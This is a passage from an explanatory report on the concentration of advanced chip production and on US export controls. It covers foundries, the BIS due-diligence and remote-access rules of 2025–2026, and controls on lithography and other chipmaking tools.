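ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, dropped out of EUV. A new competitor would have to repeat decades of development to win part of a market in which about five customers buy a few dozen machines a year. Even those customers are cautious about the next generation, High-NA EUV, which prints even finer patterns. C.C. Wei told investors in October 2026 that TSMC would not adopt it until 2030, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

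### Why Taiwan and South Korea?

Scale explains why there are few firms, but most of them could in principle have been located elsewhere. The Taiwanese government did much to start the chip industry there. A state research institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and trained engineers in it. The government opened a science park at Hsinchu in 1980, and when Chang founded TSMC, it provided nearly half of the capital. Philips, the Dutch electronics company that ASML came from, provided more than a quarter.

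In the 1980s, the South Korean government steered cheap credit to large industrial groups and organised joint research on memory chips. Samsung kept building memory fabs through slumps that drove most American and Japanese makers out of the market. Two Korean companies that survived those slumps now dominate high-bandwidth memory.

State support can't be the whole explanation, since the United States, Japan and several European governments also backed chipmakers that later fell behind. The chip industries in Taiwan and South Korea are now hard to move because chemical suppliers, machine engineers and experienced technicians are based near the fabs, and a stopped production line can cost millions of dollars before the right person or part arrives. Each expansion makes them harder to move. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC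 is turning sugarcane fields in Taibao, a southern Taiwanese city of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest advanced-packaging bases.

### Is production spreading out?

Akimitsu points out that the concentration of critical minerals is mostly built, not geological: refining is far more concentrated than the deposits are, so new investment could change it. Chip factories are even less tied to geology. Several companies are now building them outside Taiwan, with these results as of early December 2026:

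| Plant | Node | Volume production | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | Taiwan |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Target: third quarter of 2027 | Taiwan until a Phoenix plant opens |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Target: by 2030 | Not announced |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Target: 2027 | Mainly South Korea |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A (2 nm class) | Since late 2025 | New Mexico and Malaysia |
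| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | Target: 2027 | Hokkaido, pilot line |

Only TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes AI accelerators in quantity. Its products include Nvidia's Blackwell chips and more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to UDN's *川普兩度喊台積電投資3,650億美元* (2026). TSMC claims yields comparable to those in Taiwan, in background material in the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Chen reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) that the fab also contributes to profits. These results are fairly good evidence that American workers can run an advanced fab.

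In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that Arizona still accounted for less than 5 per cent of leading-edge production, and expected it not to reduce dependence on Taiwan materially before 2028. The second fab shows why growth is slow. TSMC finished the building in 2025 but planned to start moving in machines only in the last quarter of 2026. It began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will start nearly five years later. The fifth fab, which broke ground on 4 December, has no announced production date.

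Packaging is further behind than fabrication. TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun early construction of its first advanced-packaging plant in Phoenix, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). It has not announced which products the plant will handle or when.

TSMC is building faster in Taiwan than overseas. Wei told investors in October that it would build thirteen advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six overseas. That would put about 70 per cent of the new sites in Taiwan, which probably has more than 80 per cent of leading-edge production now. Taiwan's share should therefore fall slowly, although counting sites is a crude measure because they differ in size. The most advanced work will stay there longest, because Taiwanese officials want overseas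 fabs to remain at least a generation behind.

#### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung's Texas project could do more to increase the number of firms making advanced chips, because it would give customers a second supplier. Samsung began building its first fab in Taylor in 2022, and planned to start it up at the end of 2026 and make 2-nanometre chips in volume in 2027 (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*, 2026). Accounts of its progress conflict. Farooqui (2026) reported in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* that production would start by September, while the Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) describes only a trial run starting in December.

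The fab's main customer is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips. Samsung planned to start building a second, larger fab beside it in November, with production in 2030. According to a Korean newspaper report summarised in TradingPedia's *Samsung 2nd Texas Fab Tapped for AMD, Nvidia HBM Supply* (2026), customers have already booked all of the second fab's output, largely for the logic dies that sit at the bottom of HBM stacks. Samsung declined to comment. If the report is right, the plant would still depend on memory dies from elsewhere.

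Intel makes its own laptop and server processors on 18A in Arizona but has struggled to attract large outside orders. Kundojjala and colleagues consider 18A-P the first theoretically viable alternative for Apple since it left Samsung in 2016. They estimate that a cautious first order might be a fifth of the wafers for Apple's basic Mac and iPad chips, worth about $630 million. At $18,000 each, that is some 35,000 wafers, or under 3,000 a month, far too few to fill a fab.

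Intel faces the same problem with its next node, 14A, that GlobalFoundries faced in 2018. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it could not win a significant outside customer. At the time, it planned volume production for about 2028.

Rapidus is the boldest attempt to enter advanced chipmaking. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, backed its founding in 2022, and it licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM. It installed an EUV machine in Hokkaido in late 2024 and announced working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. But making a working transistor is much easier than getting a good yield on a large die. Rapidus has never run a commercial fab and has no older nodes to bring in revenue while it learns, so it depends heavily on the Japanese government, which had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (roughly $11 billion) by 2025.

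### What subsidies and tariffs are paying for

A fab in the United States costs more to build and run than one in Taiwan. TSMC has told investors to expect its overseas fabs to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin later in the decade. It can afford this because its gross margin was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but a weaker foundry could not.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for American manufacturing incentives. TSMC secured up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The grants were worth about 10 per cent of the $65 billion TSMC was then planning to invest. Samsung's award of up to $4.745 billion is about 13 per cent of its planned $37 billion investment. Both companies receive the money as they meet construction and production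 targets. In August 2025, the government converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares and became the owner of about a tenth of the company.

A tax credit may be worth more than the grants. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25 to 35 per cent of qualifying investment, so a $20 billion fab could earn up to $7 billion. As written, the credit covers only projects that start construction before the end of 2026. This may be one reason Samsung scheduled its second Texas fab for November and TSMC held its ceremony in December.

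The Trump administration has relied more on the threat of tariffs. In January 2026, it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centres, since taxing them would have raised costs for domestic AI companies. Under a trade deal with Taiwan announced the same month, a Taiwanese company could import up to two and a half times a new American fab's planned output without paying chip tariffs while building the fab, and one and a half times its output afterwards.

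The deal also included $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The department credits the deal with TSMC's latest expansion, while TSMC attributes the expansion to demand from American customers. Both explanations are probably partly right, but they are hard to separate because TSMC's planned investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion under two presidents and through an AI boom.

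These pledges are a poor guide to capacity. At the December ceremony Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC explained that he had counted the same $100 billion twice, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). Not all of the money is committed, either. TSMC has told officials in Texas that whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab there depends on a property-tax reduction.

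### Spreading production without losing control

Building fabs in more places affects the control of chips only if it changes who can refuse a sale. When TSMC moves some production from Taiwan to Arizona, a regulator must still deal with the same number of companies, and the United States gains more direct jurisdiction over the factory. TSMC is also trying to keep control of fabs that others build. Elon Musk plans a large chip complex in Texas called Terafab, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that TSMC might use part of it, but only if TSMC operated the fab.

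More output from Samsung, Intel or Rapidus would spread advanced chip production more evenly across companies. All three are based in the United States or allied countries and use ASML's machines and American tools, so the same export rules could still cover them. But enforcement would take more work, and a company with a subsidised fab and too few customers has a strong reason to lobby its government for exceptions.

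A fab outside the rules could supply a buyer barred by the United States and its allies, but its entry would barely change the concentration index. Suppose TSMC has 90 per cent of leading-edge production and Samsung has 10, for an index of 8,200. If TSMC fell to 60 per cent while Samsung and Intel each took 20, the index would drop to 4,400, but the barred buyer would still have no supplier. If instead TSMC kept its 90 per cent and a Chinese foundry took 5 points from Samsung, the index would be 8,150 and the buyer would have a supplier. How much that supplier could deliver would depend on its yields and on the lithography machines it could get.

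## How do export rules work through chip factories?

A barred buyer may be able to get chips from a foundry covered by the rules by having another company place the order. Huawei apparently obtained a large supply of AI dies from TSMC this way after the United States had cut it off. Since January 2025, foundries have had to check who designed an advanced chip before they ship it. In November 2026, the United States narrowed what they may accept as proof.

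### What each rule was meant to fix

Before October 2022, the United States mostly restricted individual Chinese companies by putting them on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A listed company could sometimes avoid the restriction by buying through an unlisted affiliate. The rule of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) lists slowing China's development of advanced weapons and military decision-making systems among the official aims. The rule also covered chipmaking tools. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, it came with two new foreign direct product rules, so it reached chips made in Taiwan.

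At first, BIS controlled a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower links. Nvidia could legally sell it in China even though its total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times the limit of 4,800.

In October 2023, BIS replaced its link-speed test with a performance-density test (TPP per square millimetre) to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now fell into the top category if its density was 5.92 or more. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal dies, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, under the main limit, but its density would still be about 19. To get below 5.92, the designer would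 have to spread each quarter over at least 668 square millimetres, about four-fifths of the area of a whole H100.

The 2023 rule also covered purchases through other countries. It extended the licence requirement to about forty destinations and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the requirement by buying controlled chips through a Singapore subsidiary.

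These rules did not cover memory, so a Chinese company with processor dies could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung to put beside them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes how BIS closed this gap in December 2024, in a package that also added 140 names to the Entity List. The new limit was 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of memory, and every type of HBM then in production exceeded it.

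In January 2025, the departing Biden administration tried to address chips that were exported to third countries and then sent on to China or used remotely by Chinese customers. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required licences worldwide, with exceptions for close allies. It capped most other countries at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until 2027. It also controlled the weights (the numbers set in training) of some advanced AI models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

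The day after the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a less noticed rule on "due diligence" by foundries. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, it remained in force, and the 2026 restrictions build on it.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when US restrictions on foreign-made chips for the company took effect. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die that TSMC had made.

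TSMC informed the US government and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo had reportedly ordered dies that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend chip. It denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

Neither TSMC nor Huawei has published the number of dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million. Lennart Heim, one of the researchers behind the standard case for compute governance, told Reuters in April that the number was close to 3 million. Both counts are outside estimates, but even the lower one means that TSMC supplied the dies on a large scale. Reuters also reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

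The limited information a foundry receives helps explain TSMC's mistake. The customer sends a layout of the shapes to print, without a reliable account of who will use the chip. TPP depends partly on how fast the finished chip runs and how its circuits work together, so a foundry relied heavily on the designer's own description. The Ascend die was very large, at about 665 square millimetres by published estimates, but network switches and ordinary server processors can also be large.

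In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. The January 2025 rule turned this emergency order into a general procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule responded to public requests for clearer checks and was meant to help foundries and packaging companies comply.

### Presumed to be an AI chip

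The procedure reverses the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below and meets the rule's transistor criteria. Companies that package and test chips for others must presume the same. If nobody can rebut the presumption, the foundry must treat the chip like an H100.

One way to rebut the presumption is through the identity of the chip's designer. An "approved" designer is a company that has applied to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), passed a review by several government departments and joined a published list. It can attest that its chip is below the performance limits, and the foundry may accept its word. An "authorised" designer is not on the list but is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that the United States trusts, such as Germany or Japan, and has no parent in China or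 another arms-embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to BIS. Authorised status was due to become harder to keep after 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) pushed the date back by at least eight months.

The January 2025 rule also let a foundry or an approved packaging company rebut the presumption by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry estimates this number by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. It knows both figures, so it does not have to trust the customer. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion corresponds to a die of about 330 square millimetres. The Ascend die was twice that size, so this test would have stopped it.

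But transistor count is not a reliable way to identify AI chips. Nvidia's V100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, has only 21 billion transistors, and TSMC made it on a 12-nanometre process that belongs to the 16/14-nanometre generation. A Chinese designer could have ordered a chip with as many transistors, and it would have passed the test if the foundry had packaged it outside China.

### What changed for foundries in November 2026

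The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route for many designers with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule released on 16 November and in force from 19 November. Most of the rule concerns data centres, and it calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", in line with an executive order. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes that unusual wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing the rule.

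The foundry changes apply to designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, countries that US rules group together as security, missile-proliferation or arms-embargo concerns, including China. They also apply to five newly restricted countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS removed two of the ways to rebut the presumption for all these designers, so they generally have to be approved or authorised. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that it is no longer enough for a chip to have fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM.

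BIS also began requiring foundries to get a licence to ship a chip to any country if the chip remains in the controlled category and its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Previously, a foundry could send such a chip to many friendly destinations without a licence.

The rules affect even close American partners such as Israel, which has a large chip-design industry but is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorised. Israeli designers of advanced chips therefore face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

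### One order at the foundry

A hypothetical company, Selat Micro in Penang, Malaysia, designs a chip to help cars stay in their lane. The chip does 100 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 800, a sixth of the main limit. It has no HBM. Selat orders it from TSMC on the 7-nanometre process, with a die of 150 square millimetres, and wants the finished chips sent to a car-parts maker in Germany.

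TSMC looks first at the process node. This presumption applies to Selat's chip because it is made at 7 nanometres, and would not apply at 28. TSMC therefore has to establish who designed the chip. It checks separately where the designer and its ultimate parent are located. Malaysia is one of the five newly restricted countries, so Selat would be affected even if an American company owned it.

TSMC then finds that Selat is not on the list of approved designers. Selat cannot be authorised either, because of where it is headquartered. Until 18 November, TSMC could have packaged the chip itself, estimated its transistor count at about 13.5 billion and shipped it. Now it has to presume that the lane-keeping chip is a data-centre accelerator and hold the order until it has a licence, even though the buyer is in Germany. Selat can also apply for approved status, or redesign the chip for an older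 node, which would probably make it larger and less efficient.

If Selat were an independent company in Munich, it could qualify as authorised by giving TSMC the required information. It could then attest that the chip's TPP was 800, and TSMC could ship the chips. If TSMC discovered that Selat belonged to a group in Shanghai, the attestation would no longer be enough. The rules can therefore treat the same layout as an ordinary car chip or a controlled AI chip, depending on who owns the designer.

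US officials cannot inspect every chip design in the world, but they can enforce export rules at the factory by barring TSMC from shipping chips without a file on the customer. That file may not identify the real buyer. A front company with a legitimate-looking owner in Munich and a hidden buyer in Shenzhen would pass these checks unless TSMC looked beyond the ownership papers.

TSMC has reportedly started doing so. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), two people familiar with its guidance told Reuters that TSMC was examining customers' major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes as well as their parent companies. The checks cover orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. The Huawei dies apparently came through an intermediary, so these checks at least target the right problem.

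### Did TSMC stop shipments?

In the days after 19 November, several news organisations, all citing unnamed people, reported that TSMC and Samsung had held back shipments. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put several shipments on hold, for Chinese and non-Chinese designers, while it reviewed whether they complied. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Reuters reported that TSMC was halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, and was generally offering 28 or 40 nanometres instead, without HBM or advanced packaging.

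TSMC has not confirmed these reports. It told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable and that it did not comment on market rumours. The reports agree with one another and with what the rule requires, so some kind of pause is likely, but its size is unknown. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Tom's Hardware's summary of the Nikkei report did not say how many shipments TSMC had held or for how long.

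Losing access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process could be serious for Chinese AI companies. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some of them still had access until 19 November, two years after the Commerce Department's order to TSMC. Reuters could not verify how those arrangements worked. The US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

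#### The objection that ordinary chips are caught

The 16/14-nanometre generation is about ten years old, and chips made on it or its successors are common in phones, televisions and cars. A source told Nikkei that the rule affects far more than data-centre chips and would delay many developers worldwide, especially start-ups in Asia.

The transistor test used to protect most of these products. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released a 3-nanometre phone processor in 2025 that TSMC had made. It has 19 billion transistors, well below the limit of 30 billion. Under the new rule, the low transistor count no longer helps, because Xiaomi is Chinese and not on the approved list.

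Some overreach is probably unavoidable if BIS does not trust the designer. A test of actual performance would separate a phone processor from an accelerator, but it relies on information from the designer, and foundries have to guard against designers who falsify it. Counting transistors avoids that problem but would let through a chip like the V100. BIS has chosen to judge affected companies mainly by who they are. Foundries can apply that test easily, and designers can't easily get around it by changing a chip's layout, but it also restricts harmless firms because of the country they are in.

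The burden would be much lighter if BIS approved such firms quickly. A designer like Selat is a good candidate for approval. Waiting a few months would annoy an established company, but a start-up with one product and enough money for a year might not survive it. There are no figures yet on how long approval takes under the new rule.

### Five countries and one data-centre threshold

The rest of the rule covers chips after they leave the factory. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. Companies built data centres there partly to rent computing power to Chinese customers, who could not legally buy the chips, and some of the chips probably went on to China.

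Shipping advanced AI chips to those four countries or Brazil now requires a licence, and BIS considers applications case by case. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files a monthly report. The report lists the parties, their parent companies, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Under this exemption, Microsoft can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, and BIS gets a record of the chips that go there. Under a separate arrangement, most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them.

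BIS also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States. The threat gives Singapore and Malaysia a reason to inspect their own data centres, which they can do more effectively than an American agency can from abroad.

The data-centre control applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Companies from other arms-embargoed countries count too, as do subsidiaries abroad. Dividing by the H100's rating gives:

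12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

This matches TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. 758 H100s would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw about one megawatt, a small share of a modern data centre's power.

At 30 per cent of peak speed, that much computing power would take nearly three years to perform the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model in 2024, which 758 of those chips could supply in about five months. A Chinese developer just under the threshold could therefore still train a useful model, though probably not one at the frontier.

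A customer could try to stay within the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several sites. BIS tries to prevent this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites that a network joins into a single pool. A customer that ran independent jobs at unconnected sites might still stay within the limit, but it could not easily use all the chips for one training run.

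The control depends heavily on what suppliers know about data centres' customers. Suppliers must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, and if the operator refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. BIS also counts indirect use, and Holland & Knight notes that a non-Chinese customer training a model for a Chinese company could trigger the requirement.

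The control also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally years ago. One that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The control exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on social media, if the operator files a report with BIS.

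### The end of the Diffusion Rule, and a dispute about 2023

The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its control on model weights and several of its licence exceptions. The repeal had some practical use even though BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, because that rule had replaced the 2023 country list with a worldwide licence requirement, and BIS later had to explain which older requirements still applied. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new text restores the earlier country-based requirements.

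Another part of the document has alarmed lawyers more. The October 2023 rule restricted shipments to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this phrase always covered some rentals, such as when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that read the rule differently may have been breaking it for three years, and BIS advises them to report themselves.

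There are good reasons to doubt that reading. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it more authority in this area, which suggests that it was unsure of its existing powers. The example in the BIS regulation is a Chinese-headquartered cloud company operating abroad, which is a more direct case than a Malaysian company with Chinese tenants.

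BIS has stronger legal authority to attach conditions to new exports, because governments have long restricted what buyers may do with controlled goods. Its authority over chips that foreign companies already own is less clear, and a court may eventually have to decide the question.

The Chinese government objected that the rule went against the consensus reached by the two countries' leaders, according to *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026). By contrast, in January BIS had eased its licensing policy for some chips sold to China, on conditions that included not diverting foundry capacity from American customers.

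The November rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. At the end of November, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) still listed basic open questions, including how BIS would judge applications from data centres and what would happen to an operator that applied for a licence but did not receive one within the 90 days.

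## Can controls on chipmaking tools hold?

A buyer that cannot get AI chips abroad may try to make them at home, so the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that a fab needs. These restrictions act more slowly than controls on chips, which reduce the buyer's supply the same year. A buyer refused a lithography machine can keep using the machines it already has, but it loses all the wafers the new one would have printed over a working life of perhaps twenty years.

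Suppose a Chinese foundry owns 40 lithography machines suited to advanced chips and had planned to buy ten more each year. If sales stop, after one year it has 40 machines instead of 50, or 20 per cent fewer. After five years it has 40 instead of 90, or 56 per cent fewer. The foundry can reduce the shortfall by buying extra machines before the ban, since they will keep working afterwards. The example also assumes that all 40 machines still run after five years and that nobody in China has learned to build a replacement, and most of the argument about tool controls is about those two assumptions.

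### Four kinds of machine

A fab repeats roughly the same cycle for every layer of a chip. It lays down a thin film, prints a pattern on it, etches away the unwanted material and checks the result. Different companies lead in each step:

| Tool | What it does | Main sellers | Chinese makers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | SMEE |
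| Etching | Removes material that the pattern leaves exposed | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
| Deposition | Adds films, some only a few atoms thick | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) | Naura, Piotech |
| Inspection | Finds defects and measures alignment | KLA and Applied Materials (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Skyverse |

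EUV lithography machines are the easiest of these tools to deny, because ASML is the only seller, so one government can stop the sale. SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew the export licence in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

ASML went on selling DUV machines there, including its best type, immersion DUV, which holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one pass:

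half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ describes how well the fab has tuned the rest of its process. With a k₁ of 0.3, immersion DUV (193 nanometres, aperture 1.35) can print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres, compared with about 12 nanometres for EUV (13.5 nanometres, aperture 0.33).

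A fab can get below 43 nanometres with DUV by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass adds etching and deposition steps, and a small misalignment between passes can ruin the die, so costs rise and yields fall. Still, TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used only DUV, and SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips the same way.

DUV is hard to control because the immersion machines that can print AI accelerators mostly make ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances. The Dutch and Japanese governments had little wish to cut off that trade. Governments have tried to separate the two uses by machine model and by customer. The Dutch have required licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion models since September 2023, and took over licensing of two older models a year later. But a machine sold to a fab that makes older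 chips can still end up in an advanced fab. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that American lawmakers particularly want to stop companies from moving equipment in this way.

### Three governments with different rules

The United States restricted a wide range of tools in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023, after months of negotiation, with narrower rules. The biggest remaining difference concerns machines already in China. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even if they could no longer sell the same machine there, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

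Suppose a fab in Shanghai wants fifty etching machines and is willing to buy from either Lam Research or Tokyo Electron. If only Lam, the American company, needs a licence and cannot get one, the fab buys all fifty from Tokyo Electron and opens on time. The rule then does little except move income from one ally to another, which gives Tokyo Electron more money to spend on its next generation of machines.

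Each government would therefore prefer the others to tighten controls first. American companies complain, with reason, that they have given up business without getting much security in return. The Dutch see lithography differently, because no American company sells machines that compete with ASML's. A stricter DUV rule would cost the Netherlands a great deal and American toolmakers much less.

Some of the figures in this dispute are unreliable. ChinaTalk's estimate that allied companies get up to 25 per cent of their income from servicing tools in China can't be right for ASML. ASML's service and upgrade business brought in €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, which was 25 per cent of its €32.7 billion in sales, so servicing in China alone must account for less.

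### What ASML earns in China

China's share of ASML's business has swung widely. It rose from 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third (Taipei Times, 2025). *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the share was 29.1 per cent for 2025 as a whole and that ASML expects about 20 per cent for 2026.

ASML's sales to China have hardly changed in value, because its total sales have grown while China's share has fallen. China accounted for 29.1 per cent of sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion. In October, ASML (2026) forecast sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, with a fifth, or about €9 billion, coming from China. In January it had expected total sales of only €34 billion to €39 billion, also with a fifth from China, so its implied forecast for China has risen by more than €1 billion.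 The company attributes the extra Chinese demand mainly to makers of logic chips for the domestic market.

Stockpiling and a backlog of earlier orders probably both contributed to ASML's sales to China. heise online's *Lithography systems* summarises ASML's explanation that it had "underserved" China before 2022 and then worked through a large backlog. That is plausible, since ASML could not meet worldwide demand during the chip shortage of 2021. But a Chinese fab that expected tighter rules also had good reason to order more than it needed and to ask for early delivery. Sales figures can't separate the two causes.

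Like the makers of HBM, ASML could replace much of its Chinese business for now. It said in October that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, even though it is raising capacity for EUV and immersion DUV by 30 per cent in 2027. If a Chinese customer could not buy an immersion machine, ASML would probably sell it to someone else within a few months. Losing Chinese sales would hurt ASML more in a slump, especially if the Chinese customers had found other suppliers by then.

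### Keeping old machines running

Servicing matters because a lithography machine needs upkeep after a fab installs it. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and carry out preventive maintenance. In a DUV machine, for example, the laser that produces the light wears out and needs replacing.

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the tools in China's most advanced fabs to stop working within a year if this support ends. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the support engineers are Chinese and were hired in China. If ASML and Tokyo Electron had to leave, the fabs could hire them, though probably at higher wages. The specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for some of the hardest jobs would be more difficult to replace.

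Parts are a bigger problem for the fabs. Replacement lasers come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, makes a possible substitute, and unauthorised dealers sell copies of many other parts. The lenses in an immersion machine have no obvious Chinese substitute, but they need replacing much less often.

The experience of YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, supports ChinaTalk's doubts. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its factory within days of the October 2022 rule, but YMTC was still introducing denser memory chips in 2025. This is only partial evidence, because YMTC depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography, and ASML could keep servicing the factory's lithography machines.

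A loss of servicing would therefore be more likely to cause a slow decline than a sudden halt. Machines would spend more time out of use, and their alignment would drift. Production of advanced chips would probably decline first, because multi-patterning tolerates so little misalignment, while the same machine might go on printing car chips for years.

### The MATCH Act

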